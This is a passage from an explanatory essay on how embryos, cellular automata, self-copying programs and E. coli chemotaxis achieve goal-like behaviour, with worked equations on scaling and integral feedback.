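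Timoshina and Zaraisky (2026), in *Embryonic scaling*, also point out that patterns of this kind don't necessarily keep their proportions. They cite a proof that something in the chemistry has to change with size, and the idea behind it is short. Let C(r) be the concentration of a molecule at relative position r, which runs from 0 at one end of the embryo to 1 at the other. Once the pattern has settled, spreading and reaction must balance everywhere:

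(D/L²) C″(r) + f = 0

Here L is the length of the embryo, C″ is the curvature of the concentration profile, and f is production minus breakdown, which depends on the concentrations of all the molecules at that point. Suppose a half-length embryo has the same concentrations at the same relative positions. Then f is unchanged, but the first term is four times as large. The equation can hold in both embryos only if C″ is zero, so the profile is a straight line. If nothing leaks out at the ends, the line must be flat, and there is no pattern. So in a closed system like this with a pattern, at least one molecule must have a different concentration in the smaller embryo.

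### How a frog embryo keeps its proportions

Biologists have found molecules that do this. Early in the twentieth century, Hans Spemann showed that the back half of an amphibian embryo can develop into a well-proportioned tadpole. Ben-Zvi, Shilo and colleagues set out to explain how in *Scaling of the BMP activation gradient in Xenopus embryos* (2008). BMP is a signalling protein whose activity is highest on the belly side of a frog embryo. On the back, a group of cells called the organiser releases Chordin, which blocks BMP. The resulting gradient of BMP activity lays out the body from back to belly.

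A back half keeps its organiser but has lost its belly side, so BMP activity starts low. As Timoshina and Zaraisky describe the mechanism, low activity allows the organiser to make ADMP, a second molecule that acts like BMP. Chordin binds to both molecules and blocks them near the organiser, but it also carries them to the far side of the fragment, where they build up and a new belly region forms. The rising activity then shuts down production of both Chordin and ADMP.

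Ben-Zvi and Naama Barkai generalised this in 2010 as "expansion-repression". A molecule called the expander helps a signal spread further, and the signal represses production of the expander. In a large tissue, little signal reaches the far end at first, so cells there keep making expander. As it accumulates, the signal spreads further, until enough reaches the far end to stop production. In a small tissue, enough signal arrives sooner, so less expander builds up and the gradient stays shorter. No molecule measures the length of the tissue. The process corrects a shortfall as the thermostat does, because too little signal leads cells to make the expander that brings more.

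Driesch was right that two independent signals would give normal-sized ends and an empty middle. He didn't consider signals that regulate each other's production and range.

Later work has supported the general idea while changing its details. In 2013 Inomata and colleagues proposed that the protein Sizzled, which protects Chordin from the enzyme that breaks it down, makes the adjustment in frogs. Smaller embryos have less Sizzled, so Chordin breaks down faster and its gradient contracts. *Scaling of dorsal-ventral patterning in the Xenopus laevis embryo*, a commentary by proponents of the earlier model, argues that expansion-repression covers both proposals, with Sizzled as the expander in Inomata's.

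Huang and Umulis (2019), in *Scale invariance of BMP signaling gradients in zebrafish*, tested how far scaling extends by removing some of the yolk from zebrafish embryos to make them smaller. They found that the BMP gradient scaled in embryos with a perimeter up to 30 per cent shorter, but still called the mechanisms controversial.

The original model required the expander to be evenly spread, but experiments in several tissues found that likely expanders are not. Mosby and Hadjivasiliou (2026), in *Position-dependent feedback drives scaling and robustness of morphogen gradients*, simulated a version in which the expander also slows its own breakdown, and doubled the length of the tissue. When the expander was evenly spread, the gradient kept its proportions well around only one position. Boundaries throughout the tissue stayed within 2 per cent of their relative positions only when the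 expander varied strongly from one end to the other, and this worked for a narrower range of settings.

Zaraisky's laboratory searched for genes whose activity depends on embryo size. The team separated the first two cells of frog embryos, as Driesch had done with sea urchins, and compared the resulting half-sized embryos with normal ones. A gene called *mmp3* was less than a tenth as active in the small embryos. Its protein indirectly protects Chordin, so small embryos break Chordin down faster. When the team disabled the gene in normal-sized embryos, the regions that form muscle and the nervous system shrank, much as they do in half-sized embryos.

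In sea urchins, the same laboratory found two genes, *span* and *bp10*, that are about four times as active in half-sized embryos. Their proteins cut up Chordin directly, and when the researchers suppressed the genes, the gradient failed to adjust properly. This gives at least part of a physical explanation for what Driesch saw in sea urchins.

These genes resemble a thermostat less than Sizzled does. Raising BMP activity has no effect on *mmp3*, so the gene isn't correcting an error in the gradient. It works more like a heater controlled by an outdoor thermometer, adjusting to conditions without measuring the result. Nobody knows how the gene's activity comes to depend on size. One suggestion is that it depends on a molecule that the whole embryo produces and loses through its surface, since a smaller sphere has more surface relative to its volume. But halving a sphere's volume lowers its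 ratio of volume to surface by only about 21 per cent, so something would have to greatly amplify that difference to produce a tenfold drop.

Natural selection could have favoured such mechanisms long before embryologists began experimenting on embryos, because embryos vary in size naturally. Timoshina and Zaraisky report that frog embryos from a single clutch can differ in diameter by up to 38 per cent, a more than twofold difference in volume, and still develop into normally proportioned tadpoles.

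### What happens inside a half-embryo

Driesch saw that his half-embryos closed up, but he could not see what their cells were doing. Suzuki, Yaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the regulative development and molecular mechanisms of identical sea urchin twins*, repeated his experiment in a Japanese species with modern tools. Each half formed a flat plate, then a cup, then a ball. The cells closed the cup by changing shape and sticking to their neighbours. More than 90 per cent of untreated halves formed a ball, but none did after a drug stopped the cells from assembling the protein fibres that help them change shape.

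Closing the cup brings the future front and back ends of the body almost into contact. About six hours later, they were at opposite poles again. The team followed dyed cells and found that the back end generally stayed in place while a new front end formed elsewhere. A signalling pathway called Wnt, which also helps to position the front end in undivided embryos, became active again near the back. In one test, the two ends finished at opposite poles in all 16 untreated halves, but they were still side by side in 7 of the 16 halves in which the researchers partly blocked Wnt.

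A half-embryo loses its layout and builds a new one, using signals that undivided embryos also use. It does not stay whole throughout, which Driesch thought a machine would have to do.

Brückner and Tkačik's review helps explain why this works for some cuts and not for others. They describe a range of ways to form a pattern. At one extreme, outside signals instruct each cell, and the cells don't need to communicate. Early fly embryos, which receive chemical gradients from the mother, come close to this. At the other extreme, cells that start out alike form a pattern by interacting, as in early mammalian embryos. Most systems probably combine the two.

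Sea urchin embryos also seem to combine preset instructions with self-organisation. The egg already differs from top to bottom, and the first two divisions run from pole to pole, so each cell gets some of both. The third division separates top from bottom. Timoshina and Zaraisky note that if an experimenter parts the two tiers then, they don't simply develop as smaller versions of the whole. If the pattern came entirely from instructions in the egg, Driesch should have got half-larvae, and if the embryo organised itself entirely from scratch, it should recover whether it is split into halves or tiers.

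Driesch knew that embryos could not always make up for missing material. He and Morgan had cut pieces from the eggs of comb jellies without harming the nucleus, and the larvae had defects that matched the missing pieces. He could say that entelechy needs suitable material to work with, but a biologist cannot use the idea of entelechy to work out which material that is or which cuts will cause defects.

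Brückner and Tkačik also show how biologists can discuss an embryo's goal without substituting it for a mechanism. They borrow three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. They place the "goal" at the level of the problem and write it as a quantity to maximise, such as how reliably embryos produce the same body plan despite random disturbances. Keeping the right proportions then means producing that plan reliably when size varies. They treat any such goal as a hypothesis to test and don't assume that evolution has achieved the best possible result. In these terms, Driesch described the problem well but then used that description in place of a missing explanation at the level of physical parts.

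Driesch's inference from "no machine could do this" to an irreducible goal failed because he had overlooked a kind of physical system. This single case adds modestly to the record of physical explanations that defenders of the standard picture rely on. It also gives limited support to the claim that a larva simply emerges from many local events. A Turing pattern emerges that way, but with a fixed wavelength it would leave a half-sized embryo without some of its parts, however complicated the chemistry. The explanation improved when biologists found both feedback that adjusts the gradient and genes whose activity changes with size.

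Driesch was right that a half-embryo has a goal in the minimal sense, since it develops into a complete larva by a route that no undisturbed embryo takes. Thinking about that goal led him to ask what keeps a larva's proportions constant when its size changes, a question biologists were still working on in 2026.

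## Simulated worlds built from simple rules

Biologists have not traced every mechanism in a sea urchin embryo, so a determined follower of Driesch can still place entelechy in the gaps. A computer simulation has no such gaps. Its programmers wrote every rule, and the rules refer only to things like the number of live cells next door. If part of a simulated world tends towards a particular state, the tendency must come from the rules, the starting arrangement, or the people who chose them. (Levin has questioned even this, because of experiments with simple sorting programs.)

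### A glider and what breaks it

The British mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either live or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. All the cells change together, one step at a time:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

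The best-known pattern is the glider, which has five live cells:

```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At the start, the top cell and the left-hand cell of the bottom row have only one live neighbour each, so they die. The other three live cells have two or three, so they survive. Two dead cells have exactly three live neighbours and come alive, one just above the left end of the bottom row and one just below its middle. After three more steps, the original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell to the right. On an otherwise empty grid, it keeps moving this way for ever.

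Small disturbances destroy a glider, even though it looks as if it is heading somewhere. Deleting the top cell at the start turns the other four into a ring of six cells within three steps, and the ring never moves or changes again. Adding one live cell directly below the middle of the bottom row instead produces a horseshoe of seven cells at the next step. The horseshoe is symmetrical about a vertical line, and the rules treat left and right alike, so everything that develops from it will have the same symmetry. A single glider lacks that symmetry, so the horseshoe can never turn back into one.

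In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul counted every possible arrangement of live and dead cells in the two layers around a glider. The glider is still intact one step later in about 183 trillion arrangements and breaks up in about 144 quadrillion, so it survives in roughly 1 in 786. This figure exaggerates the danger in an ordinary run, because half the surrounding cells are live in an average arrangement and real debris is usually sparser. But a glider has no defence even against sparse debris, because some of the cells that determine its survival don't touch it, and nothing in the glider could respond to them in time.

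The count also depends on how the observer defines survival. Beer and colleagues treat any disruption of the glider's organisation as its end. They point out that the numbers would change if they counted a pattern that immediately reassembled itself as a survivor.

In *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues (2020) disturbed a large number of self-sustaining patterns by adding or removing just one or two live cells. Recovery was rare here too, although some structural features made it more likely. Exceptions include the "eater", a seven-cell shape that destroys a glider arriving along the right path and regains its own form a few steps later. The eater's shape is a goal in the minimal sense, though only for a few kinds of disturbance, and nobody put that goal into the rules.

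### Why complexity is not enough

With enough space and the right starting arrangement, patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any computation that a computer can, so the simplicity of its world isn't why its patterns break. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who studies such systems, describes in *What Can We Learn about Engineering & Innovation* how enthusiasts have spent half a century building clocks, wires and logic gates in the Game of Life.

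Someone could in principle build a computer in Life and use it to simulate a thermostat. The simulated room would return to 20 °C after a simulated window opened. So Life can contain goal-directed systems under the same rules that scatter the R pentomino's debris. The difference would come from how the builder arranged the cells. The thermostat would protect only the simulated temperature, though, and a stray glider that hit one of the computer's wires would probably stop the whole machine.

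Complexity is not enough to make a system goal-directed. Complex patterns emerge from simple rules in both an axolotl and the Game of Life, so this can't explain why an axolotl regrows a lost limb but a damaged glider doesn't repair itself.

### Local rules that regrow an image

In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), Mordvintsev, Randazzo and others at Google, working with Levin, produced a grid of cells that repairs itself. They replaced Conway's fixed rules with a small neural network, a mathematical function with thousands of adjustable numbers called parameters. The same network runs in every cell. A single live cell grows into a picture of a lizard, and if a visitor to the paper's web page erases part of it with the mouse, the missing part grows back.

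Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026), in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, trained eight such models and described the method in detail. Each cell holds 16 numbers. Four give its colour and opacity, and the other 12 have no assigned meaning, so the network can use them as memory or as signals to other cells. At each step, the network, which has about 8,000 parameters, uses the cell's 16 numbers and how they change across its immediate neighbours to compute a small change in the cell's state. Cells update at random times, without a central clock.

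At first the network produces nothing like a lizard. Training repeats the following loop thousands of times:

1. The training program picks a few starting grids. One holds a single live cell, and the others come from a store of partly grown pictures.
2. It erases circular patches from some of them.
3. It runs the cells for between 64 and 96 steps.
4. It compares every cell's colour and opacity with the lizard picture, and averages the squares of the differences. For example, if a pixel's green value should be 1.0 and is 0.6, that value contributes (1.0 − 0.6)² = 0.16.
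5. It calculates whether a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower this error, and shifts each one in the direction that lowers it.
6. It returns the resulting grids to the store.

The target enters at the fourth step. The training program compares the whole grid with the whole picture, whereas each cell has access only to its neighbours. After training, the picture is no longer needed. No cell contains a copy of it, but the 8,000 parameters have their values because those values reproduce it. Given a picture of a butterfly instead, the same loop would produce rules for growing a butterfly. In Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’* (2025), Alexander Mordvintsev, who led the work, said he wanted to reverse the usual procedure and "to say that here is my objective".

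The designers also choose which disturbances the cells have to withstand. Mordvintsev and colleagues first trained models only to grow the picture. When these models ran for longer, some exploded and others decayed, though a few were nearly stable or could even regrow parts. Models trained to keep the picture for a long time often developed some ability to repair it without training on damage, but models trained on damaged pictures were much better at it. So the designers did not have to specify every repair. A rule that can build a lizard from one cell can often repair a lizard with a hole in it, because repairing a damaged lizard is similar to finishing a half-built one.

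Training can also produce repairs that nobody wanted. Mordvintsev told Quanta Magazine about a model he had trained to withstand damage to the animal's eyes. The model could not keep the two eyes stable and grew a third.

### How the trained cells correct an error

After training, the cells correct errors through a closed loop like the one in the model of the axolotl's limb bud, although nothing in the grid compares the lizard with a stored lizard. Damage changes what the neighbouring cells take in, and they change state in response, which affects their own neighbours. Masumori and colleagues found that the effects reach well beyond the wound. When they suppressed the small, continual changes of state in the outlying cells, recovery was significantly worse.

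Feedback of this kind can also return a system to the wrong state. In *Visualising the Attractor Landscape of Neural Cellular Automata*, Stovold, Kvalsund and colleagues (2026) studied a model trained to grow a gecko that switches between green and blue when it receives a signal. When they erased the middle of a blue gecko, it healed but came back green, without any signal to change.

The team's explanation is that the model has two stable states and settles into one or the other depending on where the damage pushes it. Similarly, on a surface with two hollows, a hard enough knock sends a ball from one hollow into the other. In the minimal sense, a whole gecko is clearly a goal of this system. Whether "a blue gecko" is also a goal depends on the size and kind of disturbance, so anyone who claims a system has a goal should specify which disturbances the claim covers.

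Engineers can build in damage detection more directly. In *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025), researchers trained the cells of three-dimensional shapes to report whether a neighbour was missing and, if so, in which of six directions. The cells were right more than 90 per cent of the time. The same system could guide the regrowth of a shape from a few remaining cells when given information about which shape to grow. Here too, people supplied the target and the correct answers used in training.

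Ken Stanley, an AI researcher who has studied both computational and natural evolution, told Quanta Magazine that training the rules to produce a chosen pattern, such as a lizard, limits what such models can tell us about nature, because natural evolution had no target form. His objection is right about the origin of the rules, since the models don't show how cells could acquire them without a designer who chose the pattern. But neural cellular automata do show that cells with access only to their neighbours can rebuild a large pattern, with no blueprint in any cell and no supervisor, which Driesch thought no physical arrangement could do.

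### Moving patterns in Lenia

Lenia is a family of worlds like the Game of Life, but its cells can take any value between 0 and 1, and its rules have adjustable parameters. Researchers had found gliding patterns in Lenia by hand, but most were fragile. In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024) automated the search for robust ones.

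Their program chose a position on the grid and adjusted both the rules and the starting pattern so that, after 50 steps, the live matter formed a compact disc there. It then chose positions further and further away and placed random obstacles along the route. To reach a distant position within 50 steps, a pattern had to move fast and hold together when it hit an obstacle, so the search selected for patterns that did both.

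Ten runs of the search produced 1,600 sets of parameters. Of these, 486 produced moving patterns, and 261 of those survived more than 95 per cent of the obstacle tests. With the same amount of computing, the team also tried 117,000 sets at random. Only 30 of these produced moving patterns, but 20 of the 30 met the same standard in the obstacle tests.

Those 20 patterns are few, but they matter for the question of where goals come from because no error measure had shaped their rules. They stayed whole and kept moving through obstacles because a small fraction of Lenia's possible rules happen to allow it. The researchers chose the range of parameters and the test that picked out these patterns, but those choices did not create the patterns' abilities. So in Lenia, as with the eater in the Game of Life, a goal in the minimal sense can exist without anyone aiming for it. A directed search found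 about 13 times as many robust patterns for the same effort.

The search program scored the patterns on reaching a particular place, but the later tests measured whether they survived and how fast they moved, neither of which requires a destination. The best patterns nearly always survived among as many as 48 obstacles. They also nearly always survived when cells updated at random moments, which had not happened in training. Fast-moving obstacles were more likely to destroy them. The tests are good evidence that these patterns tend to stay whole, but not that they tend to reach any particular place. The plankton that keep their light constant are a similar case.

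### Random programs that start to copy themselves

The lizard and most of the robust Lenia patterns came from a search with a target. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) set no target and instead filled a computer's memory with 131,072 short programs, each made of 64 random bytes, and let the programs overwrite one another.

The main experiments used a tiny language called BFF. Of the 256 possible values of a byte, only ten are instructions. These move two pointers along the string, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and repeat a section. The other values do nothing when run. In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs up programs at random, joins each pair into a string of 128 bytes and runs it, then cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the "soup". Because the instructions act on the same string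 that contains them, running a program can change both it and its partner. The computer also mutates a small share of bytes at random, but it doesn't score the programs or remove bad ones.

At first almost nothing happens, because most random programs do little. Then, in some runs, a program appears that copies its own bytes over its partner's. This leaves two copies, each of which can overwrite another program. Since a soup full of copies is repetitive, the team detected takeovers by measuring how much the soup could be compressed. Copiers took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. In one run, the team traced the first copier to epoch 2,355 and could follow each of its bytes back to its origin.

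A copier might have been present by luck from the start. To check, the team stopped 1,000 runs after 128 epochs and found that copiers had taken over three of them (0.3 per cent). When they added one hand-written copier to each soup, it took over within 128 epochs 22 per cent of the time. If random copiers spread as well as the hand-written one, at most about 1.4 per cent of random soups (0.3 ÷ 22) could have contained a copier at the start, which is far too few to explain takeovers in 40 per cent.

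Mutation was not necessary either. With no mutation and a fixed schedule of pairings, copiers took over about half the runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mainly from programs modifying themselves and one another, rather than from lucky starts or random changes.

### What the interactions contribute

Two members of the original team later re-examined that conclusion. A takeover begins with a single self-copying program, which the first study could not reliably detect. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test that could. It runs a program with random partners, runs the resulting copy with new random partners, and repeats this for five generations in several separate lines. A program passes if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are reliably preserved.

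They then compared the soup with methods in which programs never meet:

| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs | 5 million |
| New random programs, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| New random programs, bytes as common as those the soup writes | 1.7 million |
| New random programs, half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
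| The same, with one especially useful byte value made more common | 94,000 |

Knierim and colleagues infer that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to find copiers, but the comparison depends on how likely each byte is. When all bytes were equally likely, the soup was about six times faster than random sampling. Random sampling was faster only with a better mix of bytes, and the two fastest mixes came from people who knew which bytes were instructions. The soup's own mix arose without that knowledge. Still, a mix as crude as half instructions and half other bytes made random sampling ten times faster than the soup.

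Gradual mutation gave a similar result. When the team altered one byte in 200 at a time, it took 950 million programs to get a copier if all bytes were equally likely, but only 1.9 million with the best mix of byte probabilities.

A copier can't spread without interacting with other programs, because it has nothing to overwrite. The team also prevented programs from building up long strings out of pieces that earlier copying had assembled. Copiers still appeared, though somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but they no longer took over the soup. This weakens the original suggestion that copiers arise mainly through interaction, but not the finding that they can appear and spread without a target.

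Earlier work had hinted that chance might be enough to produce self-copying programs. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), John Koza found some in another language by random search. By contrast, in Tierra, a simulated world in which programs compete for memory and computing time, the biologist Thomas Ray wrote the first self-copying program himself and studied what evolved from it.

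The programming language heavily affects how easily copying starts. In a version of Forth, where a single byte can copy itself, copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, and in a variant of SUBLEQ it was 25. Neither SUBLEQ nor the variant produced a copier from a random start, even after billions of program runs, but a hand-written copier often took over once they added it.

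Monod's account left unexplained the origin of the first things that copied themselves. The soups show that copying can begin in a world whose rules contain no goals. But BFF has a built-in instruction for copying a byte, which chemistry lacks. To apply the result to the origin of life, a chemist would need to know how complicated the simplest self-copying set of molecules is and how often one forms by chance.

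### Whether copying oneself is a goal

A copier that comes first in the pair produces the same outcome with almost any partner, because it writes over the partner's contents. Those contents therefore don't count as a disturbance that the copier overcomes. A change to one of the copier's own instructions would disturb it, but the copier would then either stop working or pass on the change, because nothing in it detects the fault or restores the original byte. A single copier is therefore more like the heater on a timer than the thermostat. Mayr would probably still have called it teleonomic, since it literally carries out a program.

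The soup as a whole is different. Suppose copiers fill it, and someone replaces half of them with random bytes. Suppose also that a copier always overwrites a random program when it comes first in the pair, and that nothing happens when it comes second. If a fraction x of the programs are copiers, the fraction after one more epoch is about

x + x(1 − x)/2

Starting from 0.5, this gives 0.63 after one epoch, 0.74 after two and about 0.95 after five. The soup fills with copiers again, and that state is a goal of the soup, though not of any program in it, in the same weak sense that the bottom of the bowl is a goal of the marble. Nothing measures how many copiers are missing, and the copying slows down only because fewer programs remain to overwrite.

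Self-copying matters because it allows natural selection to start, but it is not the same as having a goal and correcting errors to reach it. One of the Forth experiments may show an early product of selection. In that experiment, the computer started running at random points along one long string of code, and starting in the middle of a copier usually caused an error. The copiers that evolved tended to have a long stretch of otherwise useless code in front of a short working part. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that this padding makes such errors less likely but reduces the number of copies. If they are right, the padding is there because it protects the copier, even though no program has the goal of protecting itself.

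## How bacteria hold a set point

*E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims towards food by following rules that nobody wrote, unlike the rules of a simulated world. Biologists have traced this behaviour, called chemotaxis, to a few proteins and the reactions between them. Those reactions also hold one quantity inside the cell at a set point, and a single equation describes the main idea.

### Runs and tumbles

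*E. coli* swims by spinning long filaments called flagella. According to Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, the cell moves in a fairly straight "run" for about a second while its motors turn counter-clockwise. When a few motors switch to clockwise, the flagella fly apart and the cell "tumbles" for about a tenth of a second. It then sets off in a random new direction.

The cell is too small to compare food concentrations at its two ends, so it compares them over time. While the concentration of an attractant is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so runs towards the source last longer. For example, a cell in a narrow tube might swim at 20 micrometres a second, with runs that last 1.1 seconds towards the food and 1 second away from it. One run each way would take it 22 micrometres forwards and 20 back, a gain of 2 micrometres in about 2.3 seconds, counting two tumbles,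 even though each new direction is random.

A chain of proteins connects the food to the motors. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind the attractant outside. Inside the cell, each receptor forms a complex with an enzyme called CheA, and the complex flips between an active and an inactive state. Active CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY, which drifts to the motors and makes them switch to turning clockwise. Attractant pushes the complexes towards the inactive state, so less CheY carries phosphate and the cell tumbles less.

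With only this chain, a cell in rich surroundings would almost stop tumbling and could no longer detect a further rise in food. Real cells stop tumbling at first, but over some minutes they return to their old tumbling rate while the food is still there. This return, called adaptation, lets *E. coli* follow gradients across background concentrations that differ by a factor of 100,000. It depends on two more enzymes, CheR and CheB. CheR attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which makes the receptors more likely to be active, and CheB removes the tags.

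### How the activity returns to the same level

Earlier models produced an exact return only if the reaction rates had just the right values. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that works for a wide range of values. In its simplest version, each receptor has one place for a methyl group, and only methylated receptors can be active. Let m be the share of receptors that are methylated and A the share that are active. Then

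dm/dt = V_R − V_B·A/(K + A)

V_R is the constant rate at which CheR adds methyl groups. The second term is the rate at which CheB removes them, which rises with A towards a maximum of V_B. K is the activity at which CheB works at half its top speed. Methylation stops changing when the two rates are equal, so V_R(K + A) = V_B·A, and the steady activity is

A* = K·V_R/(V_B − V_R)

The food concentration does not appear in this formula. With V_R = 1, V_B = 3 and K = 0.5, the steady activity is 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25.

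Suppose half the receptors are methylated and each of those has a one-in-two chance of being active, so activity, A, is 0.25. Food arrives and cuts the chance to one in three. Activity drops at once to about 0.17, and the cell tumbles less. CheB now removes methyl groups at a rate of 0.75, while CheR still adds them at a rate of 1, so methylation climbs. It stops climbing when three-quarters of the receptors are methylated, because activity is then a third of three-quarters, which is 0.25 again.

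This works because CheB acts only on active receptors. If it acted on all methylated receptors alike, its speed would depend on m instead of A. Methylation would settle at 0.25 with or without food, and activity would fall from 0.125 to 0.083 when food arrived and stay there.

The simple model makes four main assumptions:

- CheR works at full speed however many unmethylated receptors remain. This is plausible because a cell has only about one CheR molecule for every twenty receptor complexes.
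- CheB removes methyl groups only from active receptors, and food affects its speed only by changing how many are active.
- CheB's top speed is higher than CheR's speed. Otherwise methylation would rise until no free places were left.
- Food changes the receptors' activity much faster than the enzymes change their methylation. The cell needs this for its first response rather than for the exact return.

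Barkai and Leibler also simulated a fuller model with several methylation sites per receptor. When they randomly doubled or halved every rate and concentration, more than 80 per cent of the altered systems still came within 15 per cent of a perfect return.

The level to which activity returns is not protected in this way. If the cell makes more CheR, so that V_R rises from 1 to 1.5, A* doubles to 0.5, and the cell then adapts exactly to 0.5. *Ultrasensitivity and Fluctuations in the Barkai-Leibler Model of Chemotaxis Receptors* (Roy and Gopalakrishnan, 2017) showed that the level can depend very steeply on the ratio of CheR to CheB when receptors are plentiful.

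### Integral feedback

Rearranging the first equation shows how the correction works:

dm/dt = (V_B − V_R)(A* − A)/(K + A)

Methylation rises while activity is below A* and falls while it is above. The methylation level is therefore its starting level plus the sum of all corrections so far. Engineers call this integral feedback, because a sum over time is an integral.

A car's cruise control shows why the sum matters. Suppose the controller opens the throttle one notch for every km/h the car is too slow, and a hill requires five extra notches. The car will climb 5 km/h too slowly, because at the right speed the controller would add no extra throttle. An integral controller keeps opening the throttle until the car reaches the right speed, then holds the throttle where it is. Methylation does the same job in *E. coli*. With food present, the cell keeps the extra methyl groups after the error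 has gone.

*Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2000) proved that integral feedback is built into the Barkai-Leibler model. It also argued that any system that adapts perfectly without fine-tuning must contain integral feedback in some form. If so, a biologist who finds such adaptation in another cell can expect integral feedback there before identifying the proteins involved.

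### Changing the amounts of protein

In 1999 Uri Alon and colleagues, including Barkai and Leibler, tested the model by changing how much of each protein the cells made. They filmed swimming bacteria, added a large dose of the attractant aspartate, and measured how often the cells tumbled before the dose and after adapting to it. In the table, a precision of 1 means the cells returned exactly to their original tumbling rate.

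| Change to the cells | Tumbles per second without food | Minutes to recover halfway | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 10 | 0.98 |
| CheR at 0.4 times normal | 0.19 | 22 | 1.13 |
| CheR at 5.7 times normal | 0.65 | 1 | 0.98 |
| CheB at 0.4 times normal | 0.66 | 7 | 0.98 |
| CheB at 12 times normal | 0.14 | 15 | 1.09 |
| No CheZ (which removes phosphate from CheY) | 1.6 | 10 | 1.1 |

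More CheR raised the tumbling rate and more CheB lowered it, as the formula for A* predicts. Precision stayed close to 1, although the CheR measurements scattered between about 0.8 and 1.2 with no trend. A model that needed finely tuned rates would have predicted a clear loss of precision.

The team raised CheR to as much as 50 times its normal level, and adaptation still looked exact. The simple equation can't explain that. By Barkai and Leibler's estimates, a normal cell has 200 CheR molecules and 2,000 CheB molecules that work equally fast, so 50 times as much CheR would outpace CheB and break the third assumption.

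Active CheA attaches phosphate to CheB as well as to CheY, and this speeds CheB up, forming a feedback loop. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) attributes the integral feedback to this loop. But Alon's team also tested cells whose CheB lacked the part that receives the phosphate, and they still adapted with a precision of 0.90 ± 0.13. The loop may have other uses, but the exact return does not seem to depend on it.

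### Where the return falls short

Aspartate was a favourable choice for the test. Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, used fluorescent labels to measure the activity inside cells exposed to eight attractants. With all of them, activity returned to its set point less exactly as the dose rose, but the return was more exact with aspartate and its chemical relative MeAsp than with the rest. Meir, Jakovljevic and colleagues, in *Precision and kinetics of adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis*, measured a loss of precision even with MeAsp, at concentrations as low as 10 micromolar, in cells that had only the aspartate receptor.

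Neumann and colleagues think the receptors start to run out of places for methyl groups. In the worked example, if food cut a methylated receptor's chance of being active to 0.2, methylating every receptor would raise activity only to 0.2, so the feedback could not bring it up to 0.25.

Individual cells also differ widely from the average. Keegstra, Kamino and colleagues (2017), in *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network*, followed 54 genetically identical cells through a strong dose of MeAsp. On average, activity returned to 79 per cent of its earlier level, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. The cells also differed in their resting activity, by about 23 per cent. Under the simple model, we would expect resting activity to differ, because a cell contains so few CheR molecules that some cells will have more than others by chance. The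 inexact return of many cells fits the model less well.

These results differ from Alon's, perhaps partly because Alon's team counted tumbles while Keegstra's measured activity earlier in the chain. *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races* notes that the motors also adapt, by remodelling themselves, so tumbling may recover more fully than the activity that drives it.

A bacterium may lose little if its activity doesn't return exactly to the set point. In Neumann and colleagues' simulations, cells whose activity recovered only to about 60 per cent climbed a gradient almost as fast as cells that adapted perfectly, but they spread out more widely around the peak.

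### Whether anything has to represent the set point

In *E. coli*, the set point A* is determined by the speeds of two enzymes, CheR and CheB, and a binding constant. No molecule indicates the set point as a thermostat's dial does, and nothing in the cell subtracts the activity A from A*. Barkai and Leibler write that the activity is "continuously compared" to a reference value. Physically, the comparison consists of CheR adding methyl groups at one rate while CheB removes them at another.

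A sceptic could object that this makes the set point a figure of speech, because almost any steady state can be written to look like one. In a bath with the tap running and the plug out, the water drains faster as it gets deeper, so the depth settles where the outflow equals the inflow. A mathematician can write the rate of change as a constant times the difference between the final depth and the present depth. That equation looks like error correction, but hardly anyone would say a bath has a set point.

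The bath and the bacterium respond differently to a lasting disturbance. If someone opens the tap further, the bath settles at a new depth. But when an experimenter adds food and leaves it there, the bacterium's activity returns to its old value, because a second quantity, methylation, changes to compensate. The bath has no second quantity that could do this. *E. coli* therefore has a set point in the full sense of a value against which a system corrects itself, and it has one without representing it.

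The cell does carry a record of where it has been, but that record contains nothing about where it ought to go. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* describes methylation as a "molecular memory" that lets the cell compare past and present surroundings. In the worked example, half the receptors are methylated before the food arrives and three-quarters afterwards.

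### Holding a level, climbing a gradient and staying alive

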